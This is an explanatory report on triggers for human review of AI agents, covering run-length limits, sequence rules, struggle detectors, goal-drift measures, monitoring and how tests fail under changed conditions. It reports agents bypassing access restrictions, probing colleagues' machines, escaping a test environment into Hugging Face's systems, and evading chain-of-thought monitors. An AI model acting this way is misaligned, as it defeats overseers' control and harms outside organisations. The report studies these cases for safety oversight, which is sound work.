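In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, so by January about one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

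The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models appeared. Anthropic infers that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. A trigger based on capability would not have detected this change. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

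Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

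The interruptions are weak evidence that people were catching harmful actions. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

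From a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API by other companies' agents, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 73% of calls and that 0.8% were irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so people appeared to supervise the most complex tasks least closely.

The model that made these classifications was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so the true level of involvement is probably lower than measured. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The sample does not show how long other companies' agents ran without human input.

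OpenAI's more recent figures show that people still intervene in long tasks. In the six months before its September 2026 report, more than half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was claiming that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Both figures come from a company that sells agents and employs unusually skilled users.

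### Should a limit be compulsory?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of human involvement. It expects that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and it would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since its customers would get less from its agents if the agents had to stop more often. However, its testers' poor record at blocking dangerous commands supports its doubts about constant approval.

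Osogami says he intends to slow the growth of agents' autonomy. He argues that humans act slowly and on a limited scale, so they can often correct their mistakes before the harm escalates, whereas AI agents may not leave enough time for correction. His argument is about future agents that are much more capable than today's, and he offers no data on harm from long runs.

Anthropic's objection to approving every action applies less strongly to a limit on run length. If turns are distributed as they were in January, a review after 45 minutes would affect only about one interactive turn in 1,000, which is a tolerable burden. The limit would disrupt overnight work much more, since a pause at midnight could last until morning, but overnight work is also more dangerous because nobody is watching.

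Osogami and Anthropic disagree mainly about who has to produce evidence. Osogami wants proof that shorter runs are safe before an agent may run for longer, while Anthropic would let users extend runs and monitor the results. Anthropic's approach is reasonable for code that people can test and undo before release. It is much less convincing for irreversible actions, because monitoring may reveal a mistake only when it is too late to correct it.

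The *Singapore Consensus* takes a position between the two. It accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long run, but calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on the action's risk and reversibility. Developers could relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. The invoice company might begin with a review after every 10 payments and move to every 20 after 500 correct ones. Even then, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, so the company should still hold any payment it could not afford to lose. If it replaced the model, it should return to every 10, since the old model made those 500 payments.

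## Which signs in an agent's behaviour should prompt review?

A limit on run length applies equally to ordinary and suspicious actions. The invoice agent might make 30 routine payments before reaching the limit, or email a supplier's bank details to a stranger after three actions. A trigger based on behaviour can separate these cases, but its designer has to decide in advance which signs indicate a problem, and this is easier for some problems than others.

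### Rules about sequences

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives a formal definition of a rule about sequences. An agent's path is the list of steps it has taken so far, and each step records the type of action, the data that went in and the data that came out. Before the agent takes its next step, software outside the agent calculates a score:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The score is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

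Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. If the invoice agent may read bank details and may send emails, permissions alone cannot stop it from doing one after the other.

One of the paper's example rules scores emails to outside addresses by the sensitivity of the data the agent has opened during the task. Suppose a company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5 and gives bank details a 4. An email scores 0 if the agent has opened nothing sensitive, but 4/5, or 0.8, if it has opened bank details. The score is higher because the two steps together could be a leak, even though each is allowed.

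However, the score under this rule does not depend on what the email contains, so an agent that looks up bank details for every invoice would score 0.8 on every email it sent afterwards in the same task, including a note about a late delivery. The company could treat each invoice as a separate task, or check whether the email contains an account number.

Some rules can be checked only against a shared record of what multiple agents did. For example, a bank may have one agent that advises on confidential deals and another that trades. If the advisory agent opens a deal file and then delegates work to the trading agent, each may have stayed within its own permissions, but together they have crossed an information barrier that the bank must maintain.

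*Agents as Software* (2026) gives a simpler example. An agent should not be able to issue a refund until the company has received the returned goods, even if the order number and amount are valid. An analyst can partly check this rule before the agent starts by looking for any route to a refund that skips the return. This check can show that the set-up permits a bad sequence even if no run has followed it yet.

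A company with several rules also has to combine their scores. *Runtime Governance* uses the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

which is the probability of breaking at least one rule, provided that the rules are independent. Twenty rules that each score an action at 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the software might block an action that no single rule treats as serious. The paper therefore recommends running new rules at first without acting on the results. It reports no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that sells software of this kind. Kyvvu's own scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not yet calibrated probabilities, because that would require many runs in which people have labelled the violations.

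### Testing sequence rules on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on recorded runs. They wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing the settings of a device. In their notation, the rule on deletion is

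□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

which means that at all times, for every action a, if a is destructive then someone must have approved it earlier. In one recorded run, an agent searches a database, reads a record, obtains confirmation and deletes the record, so the rule does not fire. In another, the agent exports data without any recorded approval, and the corresponding rule fires.

Most of the results come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers try to redirect them. For GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks (1,354 of 1,931) and 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). Across the 22 models with recorded runs, the rules fired in 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs.

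These figures are little help in judging the value of looking at sequences, because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. Every payment therefore counted as unapproved, and the rules effectively checked only the type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. The problem was worst in the banking tasks, where the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money. In the travel tasks, the rules fired in only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

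In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful action, typically one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired on the harmful action itself, which is still early enough to stop the action if the software checks actions before they run. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically. Even for selecting runs, a false-alarm rate of 29% would overwhelm reviewers wherever harm is rare.

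More specific rules did better when the logs contained enough context, such as the source of a payee's details. A company that wants sequence rules should therefore first make sure its logs record approvals, times and the origin of important values. The logs should also record what each approval covers. Otherwise, a clerk's approval to delete one duplicate invoice could satisfy the rule for every later deletion in the run.

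Logs can also be too coarse, because a program that the agent writes and runs may appear as a single step. The company would have to log what the program does or prevent the agent from running its own code.

### Signs that an agent is struggling

Sequence rules work best when the company knows which combination it wants to catch. Someone supervising a coding agent may instead want to step in when the agent seems stuck, confused or about to do something rash. Modgil (2026) compared four families of trigger for this purpose in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*.

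| Family | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| State threshold | A running "frustration" score, calculated from the agent's actions, reaches 0.7 out of 1 |
| State-action pattern | The agent makes the same tool call three times in five actions, with at least two errors |
| Text pattern in reasoning | The agent's written reasoning contains phrases about going in circles and recognises the problem, and there are errors |
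| Model as judge | A language model reads each action and decides whether to intervene |

The frustration score comes from a model of human emotion and does not imply that the agent feels anything. In five coding runs of 28 to 59 actions, the frustration trigger fired on 39% to 80% of actions. A related trigger, which adds up the scores for five negative emotions, fired on up to 83%. Once either score passed its cut-off, its trigger fired on nearly every later action, so a supervisor could not use it to decide when to step in.

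The score could only rise, because the software had no rule to lower it when an agent recovered and a flaw stopped it from fading over time. Modgil originally attributed the firing rates to agents failing to recover from difficulties, and withdrew that explanation in a correction in the second version of the paper. The rates are still correct as measurements of the faulty score, but they are not evidence that agents remain in trouble.

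The judge models had different problems. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, never recommended an intervention. The larger GPT-5.4, when it could read the whole run so far, recommended each of three types of intervention on 14% to 32% of actions. A Claude model advised the agent to step back and reconsider 6 times in one test and 13 in another with the same settings.

To judge whether the triggers fired at the right moments, Modgil gave three trained people the same written instructions and asked them to mark where they would have intervened in a single run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement score was 0.047, barely above the 0 expected by chance. One had initially marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

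None of the four families matched these human marks well, but a trigger cannot reliably match people who disagree with each other. One run and three annotators are too few to show how much people disagree in general. The run was also an ordinary debugging job in which the agent eventually fixed the bug, so it may have had no clearly correct moment to intervene. People would probably agree more often about a payment to an unknown account.

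### When a score crosses the line

Modgil corrected how the frustration score fades for a follow-up study of 20 runs. In *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), the score loses half of its excess over a resting level every 150 seconds unless new difficulties raise it. The study varied the time between actions but kept the actions the same.

| Time between actions | Runs in which the score reached the cut-off | Median alarms while the score is above the cut-off | Median alarms when the score first crosses it |
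|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The same behaviour could therefore set off an almost constant alarm or none at all, depending on how quickly the agent worked. A company might stop the alarm just by switching to a slower model or adding an approval step. In a small test with GPT-5.4-mini, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, short enough to make the alarm nearly constant. A later correction reported that agents were slower in a comparison using a commercial harness and larger models, and that the score never reached its maximum in that comparison's shorter sessions.

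The last column of the table shows the results of a better design, a trigger that fires when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score has fallen below 0.5. It fired at most three times in any run, so a reviewer could respond to each alarm. But none of its alarms matched a point that at least two annotators had marked. A score updated by a fixed amount per action does not depend on speed, because a pause does not change it.

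Even a correct prediction of failure does not guarantee that an intervention will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines cases in which a language model interrupts an agent to correct it. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without interruptions, r the share of those failures that interruptions would rescue, and d the share of successful tasks that they would spoil. Interrupting raises the success rate only if

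p × r > (1 − p) × d, or p > d / (r + d)

If interruptions turn 30% of failing tasks into successes and 10% of successful tasks into failures, they help only when more than a quarter of tasks would otherwise fail. In the paper's tests, interruptions lowered success rates by 0 to 26 percentage points on tasks that the agents usually completed. On a benchmark where agents usually failed, interruptions raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

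The corrections were automatic, so the results may not apply when a person pauses the agent and reads its log. Pausing is probably less disruptive than adding advice to the text the agent is working from. A company can estimate r and d in a small trial before it lets a trigger interrupt real work.

### Measuring an agent's tendencies

Some behaviour matters because it recurs across many tasks. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's lasting tendencies on three dimensions:

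- **preference rigidity**, how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks;
- **independent operation**, how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification;
- **goal persistence**, how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its approach when one fails.

They use "agency" for this combination, whereas Safin and Balta use the word for what a system can do. An invoice agent with high persistence might try a second payment route after the first fails, and one with high independence might guess which of two suppliers sent a bill.

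Boddy and Joseph would read these tendencies from inside the model with linear probes. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would record the activations in many multi-step scenarios in which the agent shows more or less of a tendency, and then find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new list of activations h, the probe calculates

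score = w · h + b

where w contains the weights and b is a constant. A regulator could require a review when the persistence score passes a cut-off.

Boddy and Joseph also want to use probes to change the agent. Their "agency sliders" would add a multiple α of a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv. The software would adjust α until the measured score reached a preset level. This builds on 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

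Boddy and Joseph's paper does not test whether probes can read any of the three tendencies, and they say their approach needs testing across different agents and areas of use. They also claim, without testing it, that a deceptive model would have more difficulty misleading their approach than misleading a check on its outputs. A user's age is a much simpler concept than persistence, which may look different in a coding task and a negotiation.

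Even if the probes worked, the scores would be hard to turn into triggers. Persistence makes an agent useful, and Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure might need high persistence with low rigidity and low independence. Independence also depends on the harness, since an agent that must wait for a clerk's approval cannot proceed alone, whatever its activations indicate. Most companies that use an agent through a developer's service cannot see its activations, so the developer would have to take the measurements and let an outsider check them.

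### Goal drift

Researchers have already measured one lasting tendency, goal drift, from behaviour alone. Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues (2025) found it in several models they tested in a simulated stock market. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test newer models.

The agent manages a portfolio and has to maximise profit, while market news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. Menon and colleagues measure drift at each step as

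drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

A drift score of 0 means that an agent follows its goal completely, and 1 means that it has abandoned the goal. An agent with $80,000 in stocks that suit its goal and $20,000 in stocks that conflict with it has a score of 0.2.

All the tested models except GPT-4o-mini, an older model, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering typically identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

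A company could introduce drift by replacing a model partway through a job. If the invoice agent's old model had begun to favour suppliers who complained loudly, a better model might read the log and continue the pattern. Replacing the model should trigger a review of the history the new model inherits, or the company could instead give the new model a fresh summary that a clerk has checked.

Drift measurements can also mislead. GPT-5-mini drifted more when its instructions did not say that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve the goal. It may simply have misunderstood its task. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal after 15 steps, and the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Without that change, their persistence would have looked like adherence to the goal.

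Not every departure from a goal is harmful. In a second simulation, agents managed an emergency room queue with instructions to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from administrators put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in to this pressure would have had a high drift score, though many people would prefer its decisions. A drift trigger can show that an agent has departed from its instructions, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the agent or the instructions should change.

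Drift scores also require a measurable goal, which a stock portfolio has but an instruction like "handle supplier queries well" lacks. The invoice company could instead track a few proxies, such as the share of bills paid before they are due, and review the agent if one moves steadily away from its usual level. Developers have since released newer models than those in the study, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents, but its method is still useful.

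### OpenAI's monitoring of whole runs

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During internal use, it showed some unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed, so the company paused access.

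In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. It kept trying for about an hour until it got past the restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models had given up. Boddy and Joseph would probably call this high goal persistence. A sequence rule might have caught it earlier by pausing the agent after repeated attempts at an action the harness had refused.

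OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, which also made the model more likely to follow them. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A person can therefore intervene before the run ends, unlike with OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents, which reviewed actions only afterwards.

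A user who has waited all night for a result has a reason to dismiss an alarm, so a security team would be a better reviewer for serious alarms.

OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. However, the company gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, and in the replays the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

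Some of the low-severity misses are still concerning. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, it explored other machines under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to colleagues. The harm was small partly because these attempts failed, so a company that wants to learn from such cases should rate an attempt by its potential harm as well as its actual harm.

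OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but the company relies partly on the same monitor to learn of incidents.

### When an agent's reasoning is harder to read

Many behavioural triggers rely partly on an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Two of the four families in Modgil's study used it. This text can show why an agent is about to open a file when the action alone would look routine.

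In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought had become a weaker source of evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's chief scientist said the trend worried him deeply. Passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, define monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and in tests that encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

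OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it does not show that Astra tries to evade monitoring in normal use. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides messages in unrelated text. It reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, although this comparison assumes that each model behaves in tests as it does in use.

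Alarm counts are hard to interpret because behaviour can improve while monitoring gets weaker. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 10 of every 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 90% of the violations. The company sees 9 alarms and misses 1 violation. If a newer model breaks the rule only 5 times in 10,000 runs but the monitor catches 60%, the company sees 3 alarms and misses 2 violations. In this invented example, alarms fall by two-thirds while missed violations double.

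Incriminating reasoning is still a good reason for review, but reviewers should trust harmless-looking reasoning less than they did with earlier models. Triggers based on actions avoid this weakness because they don't rely on what the agent wrote. For example, the invoice company's payment software can compare the account on a payment with the last verified one.

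## Why does a trigger that works in tests fail when conditions change?

Even the invoice company's check on accounts can fail. Suppose the company tests the check on bank transfers and later gives the agent a card for small purchases. Card payments carry no supplier account number, so the check has nothing to compare and never fires on them. It fails without any deception by the agent or any change in how the check works.

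A trigger that works in tests can fail when the agent receives different tasks, when a harm is too rare to show up in tests, when someone changes the agent, or when people supervise it differently.

### A different mix of tasks

A trigger's catch rate is the share of harmful cases in which it fires. It is usually an average over several kinds of task. If w is the share of harmful cases that come from one kind of task, and c is the trigger's catch rate on that kind, then

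overall catch rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Suppose a trigger catches 95% of harms in short tasks and 50% in long ones.

| | Harms from short tasks | Harms from long tasks | Calculation | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 | 90.5% |
| Deployment | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 68% |

The share of harms that the trigger misses rises from 9.5% to 32%, even though the trigger performs as well as before on each kind of task.

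The weights are shares of harmful cases, not of tasks, so a moderate change in the workload can shift them a lot. If a long task is six times as likely as a short one to cause harm, long tasks account for 60% of harmful cases when they make up 20% of tasks, but 10% when they make up just under 2%. A test designer could easily include that few, because long tasks are slow and expensive to run.

In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) tested agents that turn a repeated procedure into a fixed script. A guard checks whether each new request fits the script or needs fresh reasoning. The guard wrongly let through 2.6% of requests with ordinary changes of wording, but 26% of requests close to the limit of what the script could handle. Its overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of requests, and would be about 5% if one request in ten were close to the limit and about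 14% if half were. The tests were small and both researchers work for a company, Pheo, so the exact rates matter less than the tenfold gap.

A second check, which compares the script's steps with those of the original procedure, could not detect 11 of 13 such errors at any cut-off. It can accept a script that calls the right tool with the wrong values, so a payment to the wrong supplier could pass.

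Testing triggers on impossible tasks may matter even more than testing them on long ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unapproved message board. The agents were also more likely to get involved the longer they worked. A company that tested its triggers only on short tasks with known solutions would have seen little of this behaviour.

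When the mix changes in a known way, a company can put the new weights into the formula without new tests. But it has no catch rate to use for a kind of task it has never tested. If short and long tasks each caused 40% of the harm and untested tasks caused the other 20%, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 78%.

A company may not know that the mix has changed, so it should also watch the firing rate, the share of cases in which the trigger fires. Weber and Taneja's design includes software that detects drift in the guard's firing rate and sends the affected work back to the slower method. Nobody has to authorise that step, because it gives the agent less freedom. In the invoice company, a trigger that fires on 2% of 3,000 monthly payments should produce about 60 alarms a month, though chance variation would usually put the number anywhere from 45 to 75. If the number fell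 to 30, someone should find out whether suppliers were changing accounts less often or the check had stopped running on some payments.

The firing rate can also stay steady while a trigger gets much worse, because most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are harmful and the trigger fires on 5% of the harmless ones. If its catch rate falls from 90.5% to 68%, the number of alarms falls only from about 586 to about 563, a difference that chance could easily produce. A count of long tasks would reveal the change much sooner, so the company should track the mix of work as well as the alarms.

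### Harms too rare to appear in tests

If a harm never occurs in the tests, nobody learns whether the trigger would catch it, and nobody may think of building a trigger for it. Nor does a clean record show that the rate is zero, hence the earlier limit of 3/n after n clean runs. That limit is the value of p, the probability of harm in each run, at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

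(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in 1,000 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 events in a million runs, though it may be far lower. This limit is valid only if the tests resemble deployment, so a thousand clean runs on short invoices don't establish a limit for a week-long audit of suppliers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer, for instance by sampling the same prompt hundreds of times. This gives more information than recording only whether it produced one. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

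Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve to larger numbers. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts.

| Rarity of the prompt | Probability of a harmful answer | Source |
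|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10<sup>−6</sup>) | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (10<sup>−2.67</sup>) | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (10<sup>−1.78</sup>) | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so a developer who saw no harmful answer in 1,000 attempts could still expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce one fairly often.

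Jones and colleagues tested this method on prompts that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes and models they tested. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers think the risk is lower than it is.

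Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions from its developer. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and they caution that a model's answers may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

Small probabilities can add up even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

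The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in scale. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts came from the same source, so their method does not account for a change in the task mix. They also tested single answers from models that are now old, not long runs by agents. A company could still use such forecasts to decide which harms need a trigger before the first case occurs, and update the forecasts with data from deployment.

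Another approach is to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour and test the trigger on them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of doing this for behaviours such as profanity or switching language. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples answers until the behaviour turns up and then trains the model on those examples. The baseline needs more samples for rarer behaviours, about 100,000 per example if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers.

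### Checking cases that did not fire

Alarms reveal false alarms but not misses. To find misses, reviewers have to examine cases in which the trigger stayed silent, and they should choose these at random so that their own expectations do not decide where they look. If a share m of the silent cases is harmful, the chance that n random checks include at least one is 1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding one when m is 1%, the company needs

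n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 299 checks

| Harmful share of silent cases | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 15,000 hours |

At ten checks a day, the invoice company would need 30 working days to complete 299 checks. If reviewers found no harmful cases, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cases that didn't set off the trigger were harmful. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case they see. If they recognise only half, the company would need 598 checks for the same confidence.

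A "1% miss rate" can also mean that the trigger misses 1% of harmful cases, and random checks are a poor way to measure that. In the earlier example of a million tool calls, the trigger missed one of 10 harmful calls and left about 990,000 calls unflagged. Reviewers would need about three million random checks, drawn from several days of calls, for a 95% chance of finding even one such miss.

The company can measure this kind of miss rate by running known harmful cases through the trigger in a test copy of its systems. With 299 cases, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss if the trigger misses 1% of such cases. The planted cases must include the same kinds of task as deployment, or the result will have the same error as the original tests. Random checks can still find harms that nobody thought to plant. The company can find more of these harms by checking a larger share of long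 tasks, but it must then adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

### Changes to the agent

An agent may differ from the one the company tested even if its name and job are the same. A trigger that used to work for the invoice agent could fail after any of the changes below.

| Change | Example | Why the trigger fails |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now message suppliers through a chat service | The rule against leaks checks only emails |
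| Memory | The agent remembers bank details it looked up last week | The rule looks for a lookup and an email within the same task |
| Permissions | The payment limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | The company chose the cut-off when each miss cost less |
| Model update | The new model writes one program to make 40 payments | The limit on actions counts the program as one action |

Changing an agent's harness can greatly change its behaviour, even when the model stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs in the ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, but suppose an agent makes 10 harmful attempts in a million runs and the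 trigger misses 10% of them, or one. If a new harness made these attempts a hundred times as common, the same trigger would miss 100 in a million runs.

The harness can enforce a fresh review after any change to the model, tools, memory, permissions or instructions by comparing the current set-up with the approved one and refusing to start if they differ. Changes outside the agent are harder to notice. OpenAI warns that a security gap can result from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that establishing a guarantee once is not enough. That is a reason to follow Stix and colleagues' advice and also review the agent at set intervals. (Whether a change in an agent's behaviour creates new duties under EU law is a separate question, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, examine.)

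The new review can include a trial in which the changed agent processes the same work as the people or system already doing the job, but only their output takes effect. Weber and Taneja call this running in "shadow". For two weeks, the new invoice agent could prepare payments that nobody sends while a clerk makes the real ones. Before letting the agent move any money, the company could compare the two sets of payments and see how often the triggers fire.

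Suppliers never receive the new agent's emails in such a trial, so the company cannot see how the agent handles their replies. Ten working days at 150 invoices a day would also produce only 1,500 payments. Even if all were correct, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 0.2%, so the company should start with a low payment limit.

### Changes in supervision

A trigger prevents harm only if the reviewer responds correctly. The share of harm that the company stops is roughly

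trigger's catch rate × share of real alarms on which the reviewer acts

If the trigger catches 90% of harms and the reviewer acts on 80% of the real alarms, the company stops 72% of harms. If the reviewer gets used to false alarms and acts on only 30% of the real ones, the company stops 27%. A test of the trigger alone would give 90% in both cases.

Supervision changes as users gain experience. In Anthropic's data, users of its coding agent came to use automatic approval more often. People may also give an agent they trust longer and harder jobs, so the task mix can change as they begin to check less.

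Weber and Taneja propose tracking how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject something, and whether they open the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence, and a quarter passes without a rejection, the system would stop admitting new scripts without supervision. A quarter without rejections is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If a reviewer sees 50 alarms in a quarter and 2% of alarms are real, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 deserved rejection. Planted errors can distinguish a careless reviewer from one who had nothing to reject.

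### Tests that reached real systems

Conditions can also differ from what developers expect during the tests themselves. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that tests they believed were isolated had affected real organisations. Both companies had left out safeguards that they use in their products, partly to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's two accounts give the following sequence for the Hugging Face incident.

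| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
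| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own systems, and staff began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

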